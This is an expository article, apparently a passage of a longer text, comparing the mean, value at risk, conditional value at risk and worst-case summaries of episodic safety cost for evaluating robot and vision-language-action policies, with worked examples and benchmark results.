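# Mean, tail and worst-case measures of episodic cost in robot policy evaluation

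## Episodic cost and the figures that summarise it

A robot policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into the robot's next movement. To test a policy's safety, evaluators run it many times, in simulation or on hardware, and record what goes wrong. One complete run, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out, is called a rollout or, in much of the literature, an episode. Evaluators add up the safety costs within each rollout, then summarise the totals in a single figure for the policy. Adding up the costs is fairly uncontroversial, but the choice of summary is disputed because the same hundred rollouts can put a policy well within a safety limit under one summary and far outside it under another.

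### From a step cost to an episodic cost

At every time step the evaluation software assigns a safety cost: zero if nothing is wrong, a positive number if something is. A simple scheme charges 1 for each step in which the robot breaks a rule. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use two versions of it on Safety-Gymnasium, a public suite of simulated tasks. In the navigation tasks the step cost is the number of kinds of violation under way at that moment; in the running tasks it is 1 whenever the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. The episodic cost, C, is the sum over the rollout,

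$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t ,$$

where c_t is the cost at step t and T is the number of steps. The sum is undiscounted: a violation near the end counts for as much as one at the start. Training algorithms often work with a discounted sum, in which later costs weigh less, so the quantity that training pushes down is not exactly the one that an evaluation reports.

The cost budget, d, is the largest episodic cost that an evaluator accepts. Tetteh and Fleming set d = 25 for rollouts of at most 1,000 steps. In a running task, this lets the robot break the speed limit for 25 steps, or 2.5% of a full-length rollout, in one burst or many short ones. An evaluator can require either the mean cost or a tail figure to stay within the budget, and for the same d the tail requirement can be far stricter.

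Much recent work concerns vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map camera images and a verbal instruction directly to robot actions and have no explicit step at which they could refuse. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six VLA policies an empty instruction, and the robot started moving in every rollout. Evaluators therefore judge a VLA policy's safety by what the robot does.

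*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assigns a household robot of this kind a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches dangerous equipment, such as an active stovetop, or collides with the walls of a narrow corner. Some hazards unfold over several steps, as when the robot damages a fragile object while reaching for its neighbour, or backs into an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see. Each such incident adds a total cost of 1, recorded at its last step. A robot can therefore incur a cost of 30 by grinding against a corner for thirty steps, but only 1 by tipping a knife off a counter.

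If the step cost does not record a difference in harm, no later summary can recover it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 200-newton limit on contact force, where a yes-or-no verdict is the same for a contact of 201 newtons as for an impact of 500. Its severity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, reflects the deepest single violation in a rollout and does not add violations up over time. The measures below apply to that score as well as to a summed cost, because they need only one number per rollout.

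A cost of zero does not prove that a policy is cautious. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *HazardArena* that a policy may fail to complete a hazardous task merely because it fumbles the grasp. A real refusal has to take a physical form, and in the safety layer they test, a command to hold still replaces the policy's action. Tetteh and Fleming report task reward alongside cost because a policy can lower its cost by ceasing to do the task.

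### Why one policy has a spread of costs

Even after training ends and the network's weights are fixed, the episodic cost varies from rollout to rollout. The robot may start in a different position or in a different scene, meaning the layout of rooms, objects and hazards. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, every reset draws a new layout. The physics may vary too. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, simulate a robot hand that manipulates an egg of uncertain mass and friction. Finally, many policies output a probability distribution over actions and sample from it, so the same policy can act differently in the same situation. Evaluators can remove this source of variation by always taking the mean action, as Tetteh and Fleming do.

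A random starting state alone can produce a wide distribution of costs, as it did in several of Vincent and colleagues' experiments where the simulated physics was deterministic. An evaluation seed is the random seed that fixes the starting conditions of one test rollout. Reusing the seed repeats the same draw, but another seed will give another cost.

The episodic cost C is a random variable. Vincent and colleagues suggest treating a simulator as an elaborate random number generator, in which each rollout draws one cost from a distribution that has no known formula. Let F(x) be the probability that a rollout costs at most x, and let C₍₁₎ ≤ C₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ C₍ₙ₎ be the costs of n rollouts in ascending order. Each measure below is a property of F and is estimated from these sorted costs.

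### The measures

The mean, E[C], is the average cost over all rollouts the policy could produce. Its estimate is the sum of the n observed costs divided by n. Zhang and colleagues follow the usual practice in safe reinforcement learning and train their policies under limits on an expected cumulative cost, though their formula discounts costs at later steps.

An exceedance rate is the share of rollouts whose cost is above a stated limit ℓ:

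$$\Pr(C > \ell), \qquad \text{estimated by} \qquad \frac{\text{number of rollouts with } C > \ell}{n}.$$

When the limit ℓ is 0, the exceedance rate is the share of rollouts with any violation, the kind of figure Fan and colleagues report as the unsafe rate. When ℓ = d, it is the share that goes over budget. Anyone reporting an exceedance rate has to choose the limit, and the choice can reverse a comparison, as the example below shows.

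Value at risk (VaR) fixes the share of rollouts and gives the cost. For a tail mass α, the share of worst rollouts under consideration, it is the lowest cost that at most a share α of rollouts exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

At α = 0.1, VaR is the 90% quantile of episodic cost, and with 100 rollouts the plain estimate is the ninetieth-smallest cost, C₍₉₀₎. VaR at α is at most ℓ exactly when the exceedance rate, the share of rollouts that cost more than ℓ, is at most α. Control engineers call this kind of requirement a chance constraint.

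Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of rollouts. Formally it is the average of the cost quantiles from level 1 − α up to level 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where F⁻¹(u) is the quantile at level u. For 100 rollouts and α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming average the ten largest costs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)} .$$

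If αn is not a whole number, one rollout gets a fractional weight. With 30 rollouts and α = 0.05, the tail is 1.5 rollouts, so the estimate is the sum of the largest cost and half the next largest, divided by 1.5.

The literature on financial risk, where CVaR comes from, contains an equivalent formula that avoids the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that CVaR is the smallest value that the expression

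$$s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{E}\big[\max(C - s,\,0)\big]$$

takes as s varies, and that VaR is the lowest s at which the expression reaches that minimum. An algorithm can thus minimise CVaR without finding VaR first.

The sample maximum, C₍ₙ₎, is the largest cost in the rollouts that the evaluator ran, and it may be lower than the largest possible cost. In a running task of 1,000 steps, for example, the largest possible cost is 1,000, whatever the sample contains. Further rollouts can raise the sample maximum but never lower it.

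Two orderings hold for every policy and every α:

$$\mathrm{E}[C] \le \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le \max C, \qquad \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C).$$

CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of rollouts, is at least the mean and at most the maximum. It is also at least VaR, because it averages the quantiles from VaR upwards. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and rises towards the maximum as α shrinks, reaching it at α = 1/n in a sample of n rollouts. VaR can be above or below the mean.

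### Two policies with the same mean

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the gap between mean and tail with a policy that costs 0 in 90 of 100 rollouts and 100 in the other 10. We call this policy A and compare it with a policy B that costs 10 every time.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| VaR at α = 0.1 (90% quantile) | 0 | 10 |
| VaR at α = 0.05 (95% quantile) | 100 | 10 |
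| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Sample maximum | 100 | 10 |
| Share of rollouts with cost above 0 | 10% | 100% |
| Share of rollouts with cost above 25 | 10% | 0% |

With a budget of 25, both policies have a mean cost within the budget. Only B is tail-safe at α = 0.1, meaning that its CVaR is no higher than the budget. A's worst ten rollouts have an average cost of four times the budget. But an evaluator who counts rollouts with any violation would rank A ahead of B, because only one in ten of A's rollouts contains a violation, compared with all of B's.

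The quantile rows need the most care. A's 90% quantile is 0, a perfect score, but its 95% quantile is 100, four times the budget. VaR jumps from 0 to 100 as soon as α falls below 0.1. CVaR stays at 100 up to α = 0.1 and then declines gradually as 10/α, to about 91 at α = 0.11 and 50 at α = 0.2. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, is continuous in α for any distribution with a finite average loss, whereas VaR can jump.

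They also showed how such a jump affects estimates. Suppose that A's true chance of a costly rollout is exactly 10%. As the evaluator adds rollouts, the observed share of costly ones drifts above and below 10%, so the 90% sample quantile keeps flipping between 0 and 100. The average cost of the worst tenth of rollouts does converge, though it may take many rollouts.

Policy A also shows why the definition of CVaR uses an integral. A common shorter definition is the average of all costs at or above VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev used it in 1999 on the assumption that the distribution has no jumps, and left discrete costs to a later paper. That assumption fails for robot costs that count violations, because they are whole numbers, often with many rollouts at zero. For A at α = 0.1, VaR is 0 and every rollout costs at least 0, so the shorter definition gives the mean, 10.

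Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR fails in the other direction. At α = 0.2 the worst twenty rollouts of A are ten at 100 and ten at 0, with an average of 50, but the costs strictly above VaR average 100. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the repair as a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \lambda\,\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{E}[C \mid C > \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}], \qquad \lambda = \frac{F(\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}) - (1-\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

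For A at α = 0.2, λ = (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, which matches the integral. When rollouts tie at VaR, the formula counts only the share of them needed to fill the tail. If no cost exceeds VaR, CVaR equals VaR.

### Tail mass and confidence level

Papers index CVaR in two incompatible ways. Tetteh and Fleming, like Acerbi and Tasche, give the tail mass, so a subscript of 0.1 means the worst 10%. Vincent and colleagues give a confidence level τ, the share of rollouts below the tail, so the worst 10% has a subscript of 0.9. Rockafellar and Uryasev also give the confidence level, which they write as β, and name 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common choices. Sarykalin and colleagues write the confidence level as α, so the letter alone doesn't identify the convention.

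Here α always means tail mass, and a confidence level τ converts to it by α = 1 − τ. A reader who takes the 0.1 in "CVaR at 0.1" for a confidence level will average the worst 90% of rollouts instead of the worst 10%, which for policy A gives about 11 instead of 100. Sign conventions can also differ. Acerbi and Tasche treat high values as profits and look for losses at the low end, whereas high values of a robot's cost are bad.

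### Four positions

Researchers disagree about which of these figures to use when judging whether a policy is safe enough. Those who favour the mean argue that average cost, multiplied by the number of rollouts, gives the total harm to expect from a long deployment. Others would average only the worst rollouts, because they think a robot should keep to its budget in its bad runs, not just on average. Supporters of quantiles and exceedance rates argue that people can understand and check a claim such as "at most one rollout in twenty goes over the limit" without knowing how bad the worst rollouts are. Those who report the worst case would reject a policy for a single catastrophic rollout, however good the others were.

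## The case for the mean

Most methods for training safe robot policies limit the average episodic cost, and many evaluations report it as their only measure of cost. The practice comes from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, in which each step of a task brings a reward for progress and a separate safety cost. The aim is to maximize reward while keeping the expected cost within a set limit.

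### The expected-cost constraint

Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over one rollout, and let J_C(π) = E[C] be its expected episodic cost. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

No amount of reward makes up for a mean cost above d, and a policy gains nothing by going far below it. Most training methods cannot impose such a condition directly on a neural network. They replace it with a Lagrangian, which charges the policy for cost at an adjustable rate λ:

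$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ itself:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big),$$

where Ĵ_C is the mean cost estimated from recent rollouts and η is a step size. While the mean is over budget, λ rises and each unit of cost weighs more heavily against reward. Once the mean is under budget, λ falls again. In SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues start λ at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035, and on their navigation task the mean cost usually drops below its limit within about 1 million of the 15 million training steps. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, the procedure does not guarantee that a neural network ends up within budget, so an evaluator still has to measure the mean afterwards.

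Other work on VLA policies uses the same formulation. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), describes SafeVLA as setting a separate budget for each kind of cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies an expected-cost budget to a VLA policy trained in a learned world model.

### Why average

The main argument for the mean is that expected costs add up. The expected total cost of n rollouts by a fleet of robots is n·E[C], whatever the shape of the distribution, and even if the rollouts are not independent. Suppose each rollout of policy A has a one-in-ten chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs 0, while each rollout of policy B costs 10. Over 10,000 independent rollouts, B costs exactly 100,000, and A costs 100,000 on average with a standard deviation of about 3,000, or 3%. An operator who pays for the damage would hardly notice the difference, even though A's CVaR at α = 0.1 is ten times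 B's.

An operator can calculate the mean cost of a mixed workload by averaging the task means, weighted by how often each task occurs. They cannot average the task CVaRs in the same way to get the workload's CVaR, because the worst tenth of its episodes may come almost entirely from one task.

The mean also uses every rollout, whereas CVaR at α = 0.1 uses only the ten most costly out of 100. This advantage shrinks when a few rollouts account for most of the total cost. A's mean is 10, but its standard error over 100 rollouts is 3, because the estimate depends on how many costly rollouts the sample contains. For example, a sample with six of them gives a mean of 6.

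The mean also does not require anyone to choose a tail mass. Tetteh and Fleming report CVaR at α = 0.1, whereas the developers of ORAC, an earlier training method, published figures at 0.5 and 0.25, and nobody can convert between these levels without the individual episode costs. Setting the budget still requires judgement, however. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 20% of the cost at which a baseline policy settles, which for navigation is 20% of 11.6, or about 2.3.

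Finally, the mean is easy to train on. The expected cost from any state is the cost of the next step plus the expected cost from the state after it. Expected reward follows the same rule, so an algorithm that learns to predict future reward can also predict future cost by training a second predictor in the same way. The five standard algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming evaluate all constrain expected cost.

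### SafeVLA's average costs

The most prominent VLA example is SafeVLA. Zhang and colleagues test it on their own benchmark, Safety-CHORES, in which a simulated mobile robot with an arm works in computer-generated houses that it did not see in training. It must navigate to an object, pick one up, or do both in turn, within 600 steps. Their safety metric, cumulative cost, is the episodic cost C with all kinds of violation added together, and they average it over the test rollouts. The main comparison is with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting policy by reinforcement learning for task success alone.

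| Task | Test scenes | Mean cost, SafeVLA | Mean cost, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 200 | 1.854 | 12.356 | 86.5% | 82.2% |
| Pick-up | 171 | 0.372 | 7.076 | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Fetch | 172 | 8.084 | 43.364 | 63.7% | 60.5% |

Success rates rose slightly on all three tasks, so SafeVLA did not lower its cost by abandoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58% cut in cost, which matches the fall in the sum of the three means from 62.80 to 10.31. Two thirds of that fall comes from fetch. A second table in the paper gives a different fetch cost for SafeVLA, 8.984, but the discrepancy is small compared with FLaRe's 43.364.

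A variant of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs from the reward had higher mean costs (4.755, 7.496 and 18.19) and lower success rates than SafeVLA on every task. This supports using an explicit constraint with an adjustable λ.

Because means add up, Zhang and colleagues can also split the cost by cause. In a separate breakdown, the mean cost of getting stuck or colliding in corners is 0.535 for SafeVLA and 7.790 for FLaRe, and that of hitting objects outside the camera's current view is 1.090 and 3.730. The five categories sum exactly to the overall means of 1.770 and 12.010. SafeVLA does worse in one category, contact with dangerous equipment, where its mean cost is 0.065 per rollout and FLaRe's is 0.020. An 85% fall in the overall mean can therefore hide a rise in the kind of contact that a householder would fear most. If the breakdown covers the 200 navigation scenes, as the totals suggest,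 SafeVLA had 13 of these violations and FLaRe had 4, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues supplement the means with a histogram of episodic costs. No SafeVLA rollout in it has a cost above 10, and the largest SafeVLA cost is 1/35 of the largest FLaRe cost, which is therefore no more than about 350. The histogram has no task label. It probably does not include fetch, because SafeVLA's mean cost on that task is above 8, and most rollouts would have to be close to 10 to produce that mean without exceeding 10.

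This is useful evidence that the costliest rollouts became much less costly. But the evidence is a plot and a ratio of two sample maxima, and one more bad rollout could change that ratio greatly. The paper reports no CVaR or cost quantile with an interval, and Zhang and colleagues list CVaR as future work.

They also compare costs in successful and failed rollouts. FLaRe's cost has a −0.39 correlation with success, so its failures tend to be the more dangerous rollouts. For SafeVLA the correlation is −0.18, which Zhang and colleagues treat as no correlation because the p-value of 0.014 is above their 1% threshold, though it is below the more usual 5%.

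Zhang and colleagues also examined failing rollouts by assembling scenes with novel goals and unfamiliar instructions, where success rates were close to zero. SafeVLA's mean cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe and 14.63 for SPOC, the kind of imitation-trained policy from which both SafeVLA and FLaRe start. The unaligned policies kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

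Averaging over deliberately difficult scenes captures some of what a tail measure does, because easy rollouts no longer offset the bad ones. But the evaluator has to guess in advance which conditions are bad, whereas CVaR averages the highest-cost rollouts under any conditions.

### Mean-only reporting in later VLA work

Later evaluations still report mean cost. For *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 tabletop scenarios in which cost starts to accumulate when the robot enters a warning margin around a hazard, before any violation. They average cost over 50 rollouts, spread across three random seeds, for each combination of model, task and setting. Among the four policies in their main comparison, normalised mean cost ranges from 0.18 for OpenVLA-oft, the safest, to 0.39 for ACT, the least safe.

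Lyu and colleagues also report how often rollouts end safely or unsafely. Violations occurred in 21% of OpenVLA-oft's rollouts and 49% of ACT's, counting both unsafe successes and unsafe failures. These results show how common violations are and what the average cost is, but not how high the cost was in the worst rollouts. The tables contain no tail statistic and no intervals.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), who test *ShieldVLA* on Safety-CHORES, object that SafeVLA's constraint holds only in expectation and so permits "occasional but critical violations". They train a second network to predict the worst safety margin ahead. When the prediction is bad, training stops rewarding task progress and pushes the policy back towards safety. Yet they still report cost as a mean over 200 rollouts, which is 1.44 for ShieldVLA and 1.82 for SafeVLA on navigation, and 5.50 and 8.98 on fetch. ShieldVLA's standard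 deviations, 0.23 and 0.58, are taken across three training seeds, so they show how much the mean varies between trained policies, not how much cost varies between rollouts. The success rate reflects some of what the mean leaves out, because a rollout counts as successful only if it contains no violation.

In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) leave the trained SafeVLA policies unchanged but alter how the policies choose among likely actions. Their baseline mean costs for the safety-aligned policies are 1.120 on navigation, 0.400 on pick-up and 3.465 on fetch. The fetch figure is less than half that in the SafeVLA paper, so even means from the same benchmark are hard to compare across set-ups. Nguyen and colleagues also report success and rollout length. This is useful because one rival method halved the mean cost on fetch, to 1.744, while success fell from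 57.0% to 36.6%.

They also show that estimating a mean can require a large sample. In one experiment with 688 rollouts per method, they tested whether feedback about its last movement makes the robot safer. The mean cost fell by 0.39, or 9.7%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −1.21 to +0.28, which includes zero. All their intervals are for differences between means, and they too report no tail statistic.

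### From the mean to a guarantee about the tail

The obvious objection to the mean, which the roboticists Anirudha Majumdar and Marco Pavone have also raised, is that it ignores how cost is spread over rollouts. With a budget d of 25, the term J_C − d in the Lagrangian is −15 for both policy A and policy B. Training therefore does not favor B, although only B is tail-safe.

A defender of the mean can answer that the problem is in the step costs. If one rollout at 100 is worse than ten rollouts at 10, the designer should assign higher step costs to severe events, and the mean will then reflect their full severity. This answer is sound in principle, but current benchmarks rarely supply such costs. SafeVLA's step costs are all 0 or 1, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity depends on context, since broken glassware matters more in a laboratory than a dropped cup does at home.

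There is a better reply, which works with the costs as they are. Episodic costs are never negative, so the quantiles F⁻¹(u) are never negative either, and extending the CVaR integral from the worst share α to all rollouts can only increase it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du = \frac{\mathrm{E}[C]}{\alpha},$$

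$$\text{so}\quad \mathrm{E}[C] \le \alpha d \quad\text{implies}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le d .$$

For d = 25 and α = 0.1, any policy with a mean cost of at most 2.5 is tail-safe. A published mean therefore gives an upper bound on the tail cost. SafeVLA's mean cost of 0.372 on pick-up implies that the worst tenth of those rollouts cost at most 3.72 on average. The guarantee extends to future rollouts only if the true mean is at most αd, so an evaluator should compare αd with an upper confidence bound on the mean, not just the sample average.

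The condition is strict because it allows for the worst possible spread, in which the whole cost falls on the worst share α of rollouts. Policy B is tail-safe even though its mean is 10, four times the threshold, and a policy that costs exactly 25 in every rollout would be tail-safe too. But any looser threshold on the mean alone would admit some policies that are not tail-safe. For example, a policy that costs 30 in a tenth of its rollouts and nothing in the rest has a mean of 3 and a CVaR of 30.

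Real policies come close to both extremes. In Tetteh and Fleming's results, the ratio of CVaR at α = 0.1 to the mean runs from 1.0 for one policy in a running task to the theoretical ceiling of 10. The highest reported ratio is 10.2, from a CVaR of 204 and a mean rounded to 20, in a navigation task where practically all the cost fell in the worst tenth of rollouts. The bound is almost exact for that policy, but it overstates the tail tenfold for the one with a ratio of 1.0. Tetteh and Fleming also obtained some tail-safe policies by aiming for means of 5 or 10, so training can sometimes achieve tail safety with a less drastic cut in the mean.

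For SafeVLA on navigation, the bound doesn't show whether the tail stays within the training limit of about 2.3 that Zhang and colleagues used. With a mean of 1.854, CVaR at α = 0.1 is between 1.854 and 18.54. If the histogram covers navigation, the upper figure falls to 10 for the rollouts they ran. To guarantee a tail within the limit, the mean would have to be about 0.23, an eighth of what they measured.

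## The case for averaging the worst rollouts

A published mean only loosely bounds the tail cost, but an evaluator who has kept the individual episode costs can compute CVaR, the average cost of the worst rollouts, directly. Supporters of CVaR would use it to judge whether a policy is safe enough, because it rises whenever one of the worst rollouts gets worse. In the mean, many easy rollouts can offset a few terrible ones, and VaR gives only the cost at which the tail begins.

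### From bank capital to robots

For many years VaR was the standard measure of market risk in banking. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that a sound measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. VaR lacks one of these, subadditivity, which they described as "a merger does not create extra risk". CVaR has all four. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to minimise CVaR efficiently, and their 2002 paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete losses.

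Regulators took longer to adopt CVaR. The Basel Committee (2012), which sets international capital standards for banks, proposed replacing VaR with CVaR, which it called expected shortfall, to capture "tail risk" better. It made the change in its January 2016 standard and kept it in the later *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*. Rau-Bredow, a critic of the subadditivity requirement, attributes the decision to VaR's failure to meet that requirement.

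This record has only limited relevance to robots. A bank's losses are all in money, and a gain on one position can offset a loss on another, but a robot's nine safe deliveries do not make up for injuring someone on the tenth.

### A deposit against a robot's costs

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) applied the financial argument to robots. They doubted that a passenger would be satisfied with a car that does not crash on average, but noted that a car required never to crash would never drive. They wanted a principled way to choose a measure between the mean and the worst case.

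To find a risk measure, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to convince the agency that the owner can cover any costs, such as repairs after an accident. The deposit, ρ(C), is the robot's risk. A risk-neutral agency asks for the mean cost, and a very cautious one asks for the largest possible cost. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are measured in money, then propose six axioms for the deposit. The first four rows below are the coherence properties from finance.

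| Axiom | Condition | Reading for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If C ≤ C′ in every outcome, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′) | A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain never needs a larger deposit. |
| Translation invariance | ρ(C + k) = ρ(C) + k | A fixed charge of k on every run raises the deposit by k. |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βC) = βρ(C) for β ≥ 0 | Pricing damage in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100. |
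| Subadditivity | ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′) | Two robots running together need no more than their two separate deposits. |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(C + C′) = ρ(C) + ρ(C′) if C and C′ rise and fall together | Two robots that always do badly in the same conditions get no discount. |
| Law invariance | If C and C′ have the same distribution, then ρ(C) = ρ(C′) | Two tasks with the same odds of each cost need the same deposit. |

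These conditions exclude some popular measures, including the mean plus a multiple of the variance, which roboticists often use. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first never costs more than the second, yet its mean plus variance is 3.75 and the second's is 3.44, so the agency would demand a larger deposit for the better controller. The conditions also exclude VaR, which satisfies every axiom except subadditivity.

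CVaR satisfies all six axioms, but so do the mean and the worst case, so the axioms don't single out CVaR or determine how cautious the agency should be. CVaR still has a special role, because every measure that satisfies all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail masses.

Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about two of their own axioms, including subadditivity. A humanoid robot may incur one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It cannot do one of these subtasks without the other, so it's unclear what the axiom's separate deposits would refer to.

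### Adding up two subtasks

VaR is not subadditive, because the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose a robot has two independent subtasks, each with a 4% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costing nothing. At α = 0.05, each subtask has a VaR of 0, because fewer than 5% of its rollouts cost anything. When the robot does both, the total is 200 with probability 0.04² = 0.0016 and 100 with probability 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768. The total is therefore above zero in 7.84% of rollouts, and VaR rises to 100. An agency that used VaR to set deposits would require none for either subtask alone but 100 for the pair.

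The worst 5% of rollouts of a single subtask consist of the 4% that cost 100 and another 1% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 80. For the pair,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2 ,$$

which is well below the sum of the separate figures, 160. If the two subtasks always failed together, the pair would cost 200 in 4% of rollouts and its CVaR would be exactly 160, as comonotone additivity requires. Its VaR would fall back to 0. Measured by VaR, the robot looks safest when its failures coincide.

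An evaluator who has tested two subtasks separately can therefore add their CVaRs to get an upper bound on the CVaR of the combined task, regardless of how the failures are related. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) survey tail measures in planning, control and verification in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, and they consider VaR of limited use where several risks need to be assessed together.

The limit holds only if each subtask has the same cost distribution in the combined task as it has alone, which is a strong assumption. SafeVLA's mean costs on navigation and pick-up total about 2.2, but its mean cost on fetch, which combines them, is more than three times as high. A robot that has just driven up to a cluttered shelf is presumably in a worse position to grasp an object than one that starts in front of the shelf.

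### CVaR as a minimum and as a maximum

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the smallest value of s + E[max(C − s, 0)]/α, can also be explained in the agency's terms. The owner deposits s in advance and pays a penalty of 1/α per unit of cost above s. Raising s by one unit adds 1 to the deposit and reduces the expected penalty by about Pr(C > s)/α. This is worthwhile while more than a share α of rollouts cost more than s, so the owner stops at VaR, where the expected total bill is CVaR. For a single subtask from the example, the expression is 80 + 0.2s for s between 0 and 100, which is lowest at s = 0, where it equals 80.

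Any other choice of s gives a value at least as high as CVaR. Setting s = 0 gives E[C]/α, the same upper bound on tail cost that follows from a published mean.

Rockafellar and Uryasev designed the formula for choosing investment portfolios. If the loss is a convex function of the decision, minimising CVaR is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. For a portfolio with sampled returns, it reduces to linear programming. The cost of a neural-network policy isn't convex in the network's weights, so robot training can still use the formula but isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

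CVaR is also a maximum. Imagine an adversary who may change how often each outcome occurs, but may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. The highest mean cost that the adversary can produce is CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \max_{Q}\; \mathrm{E}_{Q}[C] \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(\omega) \le \frac{P(\omega)}{\alpha}\ \text{ for every outcome } \omega .$$

Here P is the distribution in the test and Q is the adversary's version. In a test of 100 rollouts, each has a weight of 1/100. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise a weight to at most 1/10, and maximizes the mean cost by giving that weight to each of the ten highest-cost rollouts. As Akella and colleagues explain, every coherent measure is the worst mean over some set of distributions, and the measures differ only in the set.

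CVaR can bound the mean cost under conditions that differ from the test. This is perhaps the best argument for using it in robotics, since test conditions rarely match the conditions of use. If no situation is more than ten times as common in homes as it was in the test, the mean cost in homes is at most the test distribution's CVaR at α = 0.1. This bound does not cover situations that had zero probability in the test, such as encounters with toddlers if no test scene contained one.

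### Mixing scenes

The minimisation formula also determines what happens when an evaluator pools rollouts from different scenes. For a fixed s, the expression to be minimised is an ordinary average, so its value for a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of its two separate values. Choosing the best s for each distribution separately can only give a lower or equal result than using one s for both. Hence, for any weight w between 0 and 1,

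$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big(wF_1 + (1-w)F_2\big) \;\ge\; w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(F_1) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(F_2).$$

An average of per-scene CVaRs, weighted by how common the scenes are, can understate the pooled CVaR but never overstate it. Mathematicians call this property concavity in the distribution. Suppose a robot completes 100 rollouts in a kitchen, where five cost 50 and the rest nothing, and 100 in a hallway, where every rollout costs 25. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 25 in each scene, which just meets a budget of 25. The worst twenty of the pooled rollouts are the five at 50 and fifteen at 25, so the pooled CVaR is 31.25, which exceeds the budget.

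This is consistent with subadditivity, which concerns adding two costs within the same rollout, but some theorists see it as a defect. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, consider it plausible that tossing a coin between two equally risky prospects should leave the risk unchanged. The only coherent measures that meet this condition are expectiles, a family of averages, including the mean, that can give more weight to costs above the expectile than to costs below it.

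Majumdar and Pavone describe a related difficulty for robots that plan ahead. A policy can exceed its risk limit before the robot knows whether it is in the kitchen or the hallway, yet meet that limit in either place once the robot finds out. They propose applying a risk measure at each time step and nesting the results, though they concede that the outcome is harder to interpret. An evaluator who scores complete rollouts makes no decisions midway and can keep the simpler average of the worst rollouts, as long as the report states which rollouts were pooled.

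### CVaR in safe reinforcement learning

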